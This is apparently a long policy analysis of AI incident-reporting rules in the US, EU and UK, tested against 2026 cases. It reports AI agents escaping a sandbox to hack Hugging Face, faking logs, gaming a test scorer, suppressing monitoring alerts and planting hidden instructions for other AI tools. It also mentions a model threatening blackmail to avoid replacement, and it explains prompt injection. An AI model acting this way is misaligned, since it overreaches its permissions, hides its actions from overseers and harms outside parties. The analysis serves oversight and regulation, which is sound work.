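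AISI concluded that the agent deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task. This doesn't fit neatly with either premise. The agent was trying to do what its testers had asked, so it was hardly an enemy, but it also concealed its actions when someone objected, which a faulty tool doesn't do. The difference may not matter much for the design of safeguards, since a monitor that depends on the agent's honesty would have failed in either case.

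The April and August findings are consistent, since AISI tested different models for different behaviour. Nobody would expect a test of research sabotage to reveal how an agent treats strangers on the internet. But the findings show that a clean result in one simulated setting can prove little about a model with wider access. Simulations can also produce bad results. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

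### What AISI advises

AISI's tests show a developer what a model did, but they don't oblige the developer to act on the results. AISI's advice is separate from its tests.

The advice that places the least trust in models followed the July incident, and AISI addressed it to itself and other evaluators. It recommended that evaluators justify internet access each time, monitor evaluations as they run, and assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. AISI wrote that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". AISI had just relied on the opposite assumption, but this states the untrusted-model premise as clearly as anything in the binding rules.

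AISI also paused its own highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had made all three changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI's advice to developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), followed on 12 October. It argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as addressing gaps in training and evaluation. This supports rules that start before release, as the EU Code's security provisions do.

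But AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes that best practice could later inform formal technical standards. Its caution is understandable, because it needs developers to keep giving it access to their models. It also means that a company can agree with AISI's advice on containment without following it.

### American guidance on misuse

The main American guidance for developers of frontier models addresses a different risk. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, concerns people who use a model to cause harm. A "dual-use" model can serve both good and bad purposes, as when knowledge of viruses helps both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. The guidance belongs with the supervised-tool premise because it treats the model as an instrument.

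*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025) reports that the US AI Safety Institute released this second draft as a set of voluntary practices in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called it a draft in an update dated March 2026.

The focus on misuse doesn't imply that AI poses no other risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed the draft's more explicit statement of its limited scope, noting that it also leaves out problems such as bias and unlawful discrimination.

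Still, a deceptive model can make misuse worse. If sandbagging hides its ability to help design a pathogen, the developer will release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and a terrorist may later discover what it can do.

### Hijacked and misaligned agents

Attackers can also hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and files it reads, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent follows those instructions, it does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

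Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent switches off the rule that a manager must approve large payments. If it did this because hidden text in a supplier's invoice told it to, it was hijacked. But the agent would be misaligned if nobody told it to do this and it switched off the rule because the manager was slow to respond and it had instructions to pay everyone by noon.

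| Question | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the idea come from? | An attacker's hidden text | The agent's own way of finishing the task |
| Would screening the invoices help? | Yes, if the screen catches the text | No, because the invoices are harmless |
| Would it help to deny the agent access to the approval rule? | Yes | Yes, though the agent may look for another way round |
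| Which other copies are at risk? | Those that read a similar invoice | Any copy with a similar task and a slow manager |

Both agents did the same thing, and the company's log might look the same in both cases, but the repairs differ. A company that wrongly blames an attacker will screen its invoices, put the agent back to work and see the rule disappear again.

The AISI incident shows that misalignment in one AI system can lead to the hijacking of another. Without direction from an attacker, Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI coding tools to find them. If another company's tool had followed those instructions, a misaligned agent would have hijacked it.

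### The federal practices of October 2026

The American government officially drew this distinction on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight.

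An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A footnote adds that actions caused by prompt injection, or by a backdoor deliberately built into the model, count as instructed. The definition therefore covers the agent that removed the rule by itself but not the one that obeyed the instructions in the invoice. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sums up the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

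This definition is usefully broader than the state laws'. It doesn't require deception, injury or an increase in catastrophic risk, so it covers an agent that openly switches off a monitor. Any operator, such as a hospital, can set the limits, not only the developer. The limits can also be implicit, so an evaluator couldn't argue that an agent broke no rule because nobody had told it not to contact strangers.

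The definition also lets investigators avoid deciding whether the agent was hostile. They have to find out whether anyone told it to act, which they can often do from its inputs. New York's original RAISE Act similarly covered a model acting "other than at the request of a user", but that wording didn't clearly separate serious cases from trivial ones. The federal agencies use the word "significant" to make this distinction and list severity scores as future work, so they haven't fully solved the problem either.

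Several of the practices treat the agent as a capable opponent. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to design their security assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also advise limiting each agent's access to what its task requires, restricting communication between agents, and paying particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. Under the guidance, organisations should use both people and AI systems to attack their own controls before relying on them, but they shouldn't run the attacking AI systems where an out-of-scope action could harm a critical system.

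That last group of practices comes close to asking for proof that safeguards hold, which none of the state laws does. The monitoring practices add that organisations should attack their monitors as well, and should have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or is tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Shutting agents down after tampering is a good rule for an untrusted model because nobody has to find out who was responsible first. Before restarting the agents, staff should check that the monitors, logs and other barriers work.

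Other practices, such as giving agents clear instructions about the scope of their task, suit a cooperative agent. Clear instructions would probably have helped in AISI's tests and take almost no effort to write, but they do little against an agent that is prepared to ignore them. The agencies recommend both kinds of practice, and a careful organisation would follow both.

None of this guidance is compulsory. The agencies ask organisations to meet their existing legal reporting duties and to share details of control incidents and near misses with the government voluntarily. A company whose agent openly disabled a monitor could follow the federal advice and report the incident, but California's law would not require it to do so.

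### The dispute over hijacked agents

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga criticises the agencies for leaving hijacked agents out of the definition. He counts roughly 30 disclosures by four AI companies between July and October 2026 of agents acting without authorisation in training or tests. About half of these incidents affected an outside party. The practices weren't written for those outsiders, because they weren't training or evaluating agents.

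His company sells security services, so he stands to gain if such guidance reaches a wider audience, but the objection has some merit. When an agent starts deleting files, nobody knows at first whether it was hijacked. Finding a hidden instruction on a web page the agent had read might take days, and the company has to choose an emergency procedure before then.

The exclusion makes more sense once the emergency is over. The agencies want to learn how often agents exceed their instructions, and a count that included every successful prompt injection would mostly measure how active attackers had been. It would probably be best to follow the same procedure for both kinds of incident in the first hours, then categorize them separately for the investigation.

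MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update its general guide to incident response. The agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, where a hijacked agent would belong, and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The second part would group together a criminal's request, a software bug and a misaligned agent, although they call for quite different safeguards.

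The plans grew out of a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If they are right, guidance for both will need to include barriers that work before anyone responds.

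## The rules applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. The attack is a good test of the reporting rules because it fits none of them neatly, and because OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts of it.

### What the agents did

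OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that OpenAI calls an internal prototype. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no open route to the internet.

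| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on an internal OpenAI service. A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find the compromise and take the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
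| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

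Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

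Mission Local reports that the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded. As a result, the public evidence about the agents is better than the evidence about what OpenAI knew and when, which is what most of the reporting deadlines depend on.

### Whether California's deception item applies

Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require deaths, injuries or enormous damage, and there is no sign that the attack caused any of these. That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

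The evidence of deception is fairly good. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. In June, agents had also presented a forged credential to one of OpenAI's services. OpenAI could fairly answer, about the escape, that a forged credential fools a machine and not the company, and that exploiting a software flaw doesn't deceive anybody. That answer doesn't work for the logs, because they exist so that people can find out what an agent did.

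The agents' motive matters for the next part of the definition. If they had only wanted the answers, they would have been stealing from a third party, which the item doesn't cover. But they were also trying to make OpenAI's scorer record cheating as success. OpenAI says it uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so the scorer is arguably one of its controls.

OpenAI has a decent reply to this as well. Cheating, unlike sandbagging, raises the score, so the model would look better at hacking than it was and would probably get stricter safeguards. The faked logs are again the better evidence, because they would have misled OpenAI about what its agents were doing whether the score rose or fell.

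The item also excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running seems too broad. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it was meant to test whether agents would falsify records. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test, which would be an odd description if it had designed the test to produce them.

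OpenAI could still argue that "this behavior" should be read in context. It gave agents a hacking test with the filters off, and hacking the test itself is a foreseeable result. But this argument covers at most what the agents did inside the test environment, because Hugging Face's servers were never part of the evaluation.

The last requirement is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and both sides have more to work with here.

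- **For a duty to report:** a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the kinds of conduct in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents carried one out together over several days, and they obtained the equivalent of administrator control over a cluster of another company's servers. Agents with the same abilities could do far more damage at a hospital or a power company.
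- **Against it:** the agents took four code repositories and some limited internal data, which is far short of what the Act counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI stresses that it ran the models without the safeguards it uses in its products. One can also object that it was the hacking that demonstrated the risk, and that the falsified logs added little to it.

The last objection is probably OpenAI's best argument, because the Act ties the increase in risk to the manner of the deception. Still, falsified logs make an attack harder to notice and stop, so the deception and the increase in risk are not really separate. OpenAI could reasonably defend a decision not to report, but a regulator would have had a respectable case for demanding a report.

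The state agreed with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), told legislators on 10 August that the attack did not meet the threshold. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports 16 days later, so there was no public evidence of log tampering when he testified, though OES may have known more privately. In the remark quoted, Snow didn't say which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

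The other duties California imposes wouldn't have helped much either. In its published framework, OpenAI promises to run models in a sandbox, with restricted outgoing connections "by default". It did both, so it appears to have kept this promise even though the agents got out. OpenAI might also have to cover the attack in its next quarterly summary of the risks of internal use, if testing a model counts as using it, but that summary would be confidential.

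### Whether the EU Code reaches an unreleased model

The EU Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model, whether or not the model deceived anyone and whatever the purpose of the test. An intrusion into another company's production servers, with stolen credentials and copied code, fits the ordinary meaning of "serious cybersecurity breach." It would be hard to call administrator-level control of a company's servers minor, although OpenAI could point out that the agents reached only limited data.

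The Code less clearly covers the model that did most of the hacking, because the AI Act's definition leaves out pre-release research and prototype models. OpenAI describes the main model as an "internal-only research model prototype that was not intended for release", which is very close to the exclusion's wording. The Commission does count some models that a company uses only internally, but a prototype taking a hacking test doesn't look like one of them.

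The definition still contains the exclusion, although there are good reasons to want the reporting duty to apply. The AI Office could argue that the Act expressly covers risks that stem from development, and that the Code's security duties protect unreleased models. It would be strange if a developer had to guard a model against theft but could stay silent when the same model attacked somebody else. A company could also keep its most capable model outside the reporting rules by never planning to release it.

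The Office could more easily establish a duty to report through GPT-5.6 Sol than through the prototype. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that only one of the two models was unreleased, so GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably on the market. OpenAI attributes the code that ran on the 41 servers to agents powered by one model or the other, but doesn't say how much each model contributed. If OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, that model's involvement would trigger the duty to report, even if the prototype was responsible for most of the attack.

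Before the agents attacked Hugging Face, they attacked OpenAI. In June they gained administrator rights that gave them control of a service shared by many of the company's research projects, which is the kind of access that insider threat programmes exist to prevent. However, the Code defines an insider threat as a "hostile" operation, and OpenAI attributes everything the agents did to their efforts to pass a test. The distinction is little help to a defender, because agents with no apparent hostility still took over part of their developer's infrastructure and then broke into another company's.

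### How New York's law would have applied

The RAISE Act was not in force in July. It and Illinois's law share California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the same arguments about deception, evaluation and risk would have arisen under either law, with the same uncertainty.

New York's original bill from June 2025 would have fitted the facts much better. The incidents it covered included a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request. In the attack, according to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but "were not told to leave the building". OpenAI's failed isolation might also have qualified as a critical failure of technical controls. The company could still have disputed whether the attack was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it would not have mattered whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 fit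 the attack about equally well, since they cover significant uninstructed actions by agents.

### When the deadlines would have passed

If the attack was reportable and OpenAI became aware of it on 20 July, the deadlines for reporting it would have been 23 July in New York (72 hours), 25 July under the EU Code (five days) and 4 August in California (15 days). OpenAI announced the attack publicly on 21 July, before all three deadlines. The announcement was a blog post, not a report to a regulator, but a legal deadline would hardly have made the news public sooner.

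When OpenAI became aware is open to dispute, though. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on, two of which reached its security staff. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test and learned that agents were using an internal service as a message board. On 5 July, they found that someone or something had gained administrator control of that service. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time.

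| Rule | Aware on 27 June | Aware on 5 July | Aware on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (72 hours; not yet in force) | 30 June | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU Code (5 days) | 2 July | 10 July | 25 July |
| California (15 days) | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |

The first two columns assume that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems was itself a reportable incident. That is doubtful in California and New York, for the reasons above. It is more plausible under the Code, because losing control of an important internal service to one's own agents could well be a serious breach. If it was reportable under the Code, the deadline following the 5 July discovery would have been 10 July, the day before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.

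An official who received such a report on 10 July might not have read it in time, or might not have known what to do with it. But OpenAI would have had to write down what its agents had done, and somebody senior would probably have read that before it went out. According to OpenAI, this was missing in early July, when the staff who saw the evidence understood it differently from the leaders who could have stopped the tests.

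A company could also dispute whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, which would favour the earlier dates. But the on-call staff knew only that agents were misbehaving inside a test, and may not have realised that this had legal significance. California's word "discovering" gives a company more room to make this argument than New York's "reasonable belief". The outside investigators did not examine what OpenAI knew in late June and early July.

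### The Medicare portal

In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four non-profit groups against five AI companies, mentions this access. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

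OpenAI appears to have learned of the access in August and to have told the Australian government on 10 September. If those dates are right, the access went undiscovered for at least a month and possibly three. None of the reporting periods would have been running during that time, so a company that complied with all the rules would have reported nothing in July.

If the access was reportable, the reporting periods would have started in August. Even if OpenAI discovered the access on 31 August, New York's deadline would have been 3 September and the EU Code's 5 September, both before the notice to Australia. California's deadline would also have passed by then unless OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August.

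Starting the reporting period at the event wouldn't solve the problem. If the access happened on 30 June, a five-day limit would have run out on 5 July, weeks before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. The company would have broken the rule, and the authorities would have learned nothing sooner. The authorities could have heard about the access in July only if somebody had been reviewing the agents' activity in June, and no reporting deadline makes a company do that.

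OpenAI apparently looked for other incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. By late September, its review of unexpected model behaviour had also found agents interacting in unplanned ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The same review may have uncovered the access to Australia's Medicare portal. If so, Australia learned of it partly because Hugging Face had good enough security to notice an intrusion and was willing to publicise it.

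Other cases had similar delays. Mission Local cites Reuters reporting from September that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident that had not been disclosed before.

### Whether anyone filed a report

The public record does not show whether OpenAI reported the attack under SB 53. According to KQED, the company told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it didn't name them. OES said that the attack fell below the threshold, which suggests that the agency didn't think a report was due, but OpenAI may still have sent one. OES's first annual report on incidents may not settle the matter, because its information will be anonymised and aggregated.

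OpenAI has also signed the EU Code, but there is no public confirmation that it sent the AI Office an incident report, or that the European Commission opened an inquiry into the attack. The Commission could not have fined anyone at the time, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, eight days after the Code's deadline would have passed. Since then it has been able to demand access to models, but it is not publicly known whether it has done so in this case.

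### What the authorities did instead

Most of the official response came from prosecutors and relied on laws unrelated to frontier AI. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Neither Iowa nor Alabama has a frontier AI law.

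The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the investigation the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. The industry-wide inquiry has not led to any public finding about the attack on Hugging Face.

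California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving its models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

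IBTimes UK describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither is brought under SB 53's reporting rule, though a breach of SB 53 could still come up in the first claim because the unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices. The state doesn't have to show that a model deceived OpenAI or came close to causing a catastrophe. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

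The penalties are small compared with those under SB 53, where a single violation can cost $1 million. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents Bonta mentions as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe about $400,000 in total, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could matter far more to the company than the fines.

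The complaint's figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of the times its agents escaped its control in tests. Nobody has separately confirmed these cases, and they weren't necessarily all cyberattacks. Even so, a prosecutor obtained in a few months the sort of count that the public has yet to get from SB 53's reporting system.

Bonta blames the company. In a statement quoted by CBS News, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His complaint nonetheless accuses the models themselves of misconduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes its allegation that they "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to the wording of SB 53's deception item. Another arm of the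 state found that the best-known attack by these models fell below the reporting threshold. The two positions are compatible, because the complaint covers far more than one attack and the Act also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

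The complaint also cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may fit the deception item better than the attack on Hugging Face does, because agents working inside a company are not taking a test designed to elicit deception. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI reported this behavior to OES.

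## Rival explanations of the wording, and whether law should go further

In its lawsuit, California blames OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face but also alleges that the company's models tried to deceive their monitors. The frontier AI rules likewise put duties on companies while describing models that deceive. The drafters' reasons for this wording matter because a regulator or court interpreting a vague phrase will often ask what its drafters wanted to achieve.

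### Three explanations

The drafters may have accepted the untrusted-model premise and written rules for models that work against their developers. They may instead have listed every hazard that experts raised, without designing the rules around any of them. Or they may have extended familiar security terms, such as "insider threat", to a new kind of actor.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
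|---|---|
| The drafters distrusted models | Drafters who say that models may deceive people, and safeguards that don't need the model's cooperation |
| The drafters compiled a checklist | Long lists that mix deception with unrelated hazards, undefined terms and few duties attached |
| The drafters stretched security terms | Models named in security provisions, next to safeguards designed for people |

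More than one of these three explanations can be true, even of the same provision. All three are consistent with a text using the word "deception", so the word alone doesn't help us choose between them.

### What the chairs of the EU Code said

The clearest statement comes from Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on the Code's safety and security measures. In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, Bengio (2025) warned of AI systems that display self-preservation and power-seeking. He gave this talk on 8 February 2025, between the Code's second and third drafts, so his explanation predates the final wording.

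Bengio told his audience to worry about people who steal models, and also about "the AI systems themselves as sort of insider threats" that could copy themselves out. He then turned to the Code's security measures. His remarks support two of the explanations, because he distrusted models and used a security term to say so. The words "sort of" suggest he knew the term didn't quite fit.

The safeguards he described were less novel. The draft asked developers to meet Security Level 3 on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Bengio called this a compromise, since the higher levels would need new research. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who runs the risk management organisation SaferAI, explains the level as protection against every attacker, including insiders, except states. He says insiders are hard to defend against because a company must assume that any employee may be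 compromised. He doesn't mention models there. He also describes the Code as building on traditional risk management, with the same basic steps used in aviation or the nuclear industry.

The checklist explanation accounts poorly for the Code's four compulsory risks. According to Mondaq, the first draft had six kinds of risk, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved fundamental rights to a secondary category. The drafters' reason, Gilbert + Tobin report, was that developers can't know all the ways other companies will use their models, so those companies should be responsible.

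In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained angrily that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. The drafters had therefore demoted these risks despite their powerful supporters, while keeping the requirement to assess loss of control. If the drafters had just been writing down every expert's concern, they would have kept both.

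The Code's longer appendices are better explained as a checklist. For example, the final text, which vice-chair Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, lists risks for developers to consider, ranging from major accidents to "non-human welfare". Developers have to draw on these examples when identifying risks, but most of the examples have no safeguard of their own.

The drafters had other motives too. Campos says companies had been "cherry picking" which risks to test for, and the compulsory list gives them all the same minimum. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that Meta's framework left out loss of control. A compulsory list makes sense if one distrusts developers, whether or not one also distrusts models. Bertuzzi's *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Bengio described the Code's purpose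 as creating a level playing field and encouraging innovation in AI safety.

When the Code came out, all nine chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter issued a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It doesn't mention deception or loss of control. The omission is only weak evidence against the distrust explanation, because the statement is mostly about what the Commission should do next. But it means Bengio's view can't simply be attributed to the other eight.

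### What the American sponsors said

In the September 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Senator Scott Wiener's statement lists what the bill does: published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. The statement doesn't explain why the bill covers models that deceive their developers.

The committee introduces loss of control with a boat-racing game in which an AI system learned to collect points by driving in circles and crashing into other boats instead of finishing the race. This system was misaligned, but it wasn't deceiving anybody. The committee then discusses models that evade oversight, including some that tried to win at chess by hacking the opposing program. In another experiment, Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

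The committee also expected companies to explain whether catastrophic risks arise from "misuse or model evasion". Pairing evasion with misuse fits the distrust explanation, because a checklist would more likely have grouped evasion with malfunctions.

But the bill's politics favour a more modest reading. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes SB 53 as a compromise among people who want rapid AI development, people who fear existential risks and people who think such fears distract from immediate harms. Its supporters ranged from the AI control researchers at Redwood Research to Mothers Against Media Addiction and a council of ironworkers. These groups could all support the bill without agreeing about deceptive models.

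Industry groups objected to the bill's revenue threshold, deadlines and penalties, among other things. Three of them did not object to the deception item in the letter that the committee quotes. The item may have survived partly because it requires so little of companies, which would probably have fought harder against a duty to prove that their monitoring works on a deceptive model.

The security explanation fits California's SB 53 poorly. The law's security provision covers transfers of model weights by "internal or external parties" and doesn't name models among those parties. The deception item is separate, and nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that the legislature adapted it from rules about employees.

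Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, defended his original bill by criticising the behaviour of AI companies. New York later took its wording on deceptive models from California, and Illinois took its wording from California too, so the three laws are closer to one piece of evidence about what legislators believed than to three.

The undefined terms support the checklist explanation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. Apollo Research notes that the term also appears in a federal bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Legislators seem to have adopted the phrase before anyone agreed on what it meant.

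Distrust of models probably explains why California has the deception item, and compromise why companies only have to report such deception. In the EU, at least one leading drafter accepted the untrusted-model premise, but the Code mostly implemented it through existing security and risk management methods, which would account for the background checks and staff training next to the provision on sabotage by models.

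### The case for requiring more

One argument for stricter law is that tests of behaviour prove little about a model that can tell when it is being tested. Campos warns that this ability, which researchers call situational awareness, "could drastically undermine the value of evaluations".

Even without it, testing can't rule out a very rare disaster. AI Frontiers calls for regulators to work towards explicit risk limits like those in American aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a model meets such a limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. Even then, the result wouldn't apply to real use if the model behaved differently in tests.

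A developer can avoid this problem by showing that its safeguards would contain the model even if it misbehaved. The developer then needs to know much less about how often the model will misbehave.

The other argument is that wrongly trusting a capable model may do far more harm than wrongly distrusting it. Suppose stricter safeguards cost a company $40 million a year and would halve the damage from an act of sabotage that would otherwise cost $8 billion. The safeguards are worth the money if the chance of such sabotage is above 1% a year. The company can therefore have good reason to pay for the safeguards even if it thinks its model is very probably harmless.

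Critics can fairly reply that these numbers are made up. If the imagined loss is $800 billion, the same safeguards are worth buying at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a large enough loss would justify almost any expense. Distrust also has other drawbacks, such as slower work on useful products. The argument needs some evidence that sabotage is a realistic possibility and that the proposed safeguards would reduce it.

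Supporters of stricter law have more such evidence than they did when the drafters were writing. Bengio argued in his talk that security should be designed for the AI of the next one to three years, not for existing systems. The attack on Hugging Face came seventeen months later. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". He was right about what models would be able to do, but the evidence on their motives is less clear. He had warned of models trying to preserve themselves, whereas the agents in July seem mainly to have been pursuing a better test score.

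Stricter law could also apply before a model is released. AI Frontiers says the EU Code doesn't cover models used only inside a company, and calls this a crucial gap for loss of control. That slightly overstates the gap, but the prototype involved in the July attack may well have fallen into it.

### The normal-technology objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, think ordinary security and human control are enough. In their view, rules based on speculation about AI agency direct effort to the wrong problems.

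This is a serious objection because security staff have limited time. If a company has 20 security engineers and the law makes 10 of them prepare for a scheming model, only 10 are left to fix the flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits their view. Better ordinary security and a faster response to early warnings might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. In AISI's July cyber exercise, a human maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, and ordinary network monitoring raised the alarm.

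But ordinary human control depends on reliable records, and agents in both incidents tampered with theirs. An operator who trusted those records could have followed every procedure and still missed the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters could answer that a company should keep its logs where the agent can't change them. This is good advice, and careful companies already do the same with human administrators. It also means the company isn't relying on the agent's honesty. The two sides can agree on many safeguards while disagreeing about what models are. If a law required developers to tell their best model to escape from its sandbox and show that the attempt fails, one side could call this a test against an untrusted model and the other a penetration test.

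They disagree more about test scores. Someone who fully distrusts a model might want the law to presume it has a dangerous skill even after it fails every test for that skill. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology would object that no model could then be shown to be harmless. A compromise would apply the presumption only to models that have deceived testers before or that behave differently when they recognise a test.

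The events of 2026 support stricter containment more than they support this presumption. Agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions and hid what they had done. There is much less evidence of models concealing dangerous abilities so that their developers would release them.

### Whether developers can assess loss of control

Industry has a more practical objection. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the Code's third draft, argues that cyber offence is the most concrete of the four compulsory risks and the kind that developers can measure. It says that requiring an assessment of the other three, including loss of control, creates "an impossible challenge" for developers who publish their models' weights.

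The complaint has some merit, since there is no agreed way to measure loss of control and small developers can't afford to invent one. The Code offers smaller companies some help. For example, they can ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations.

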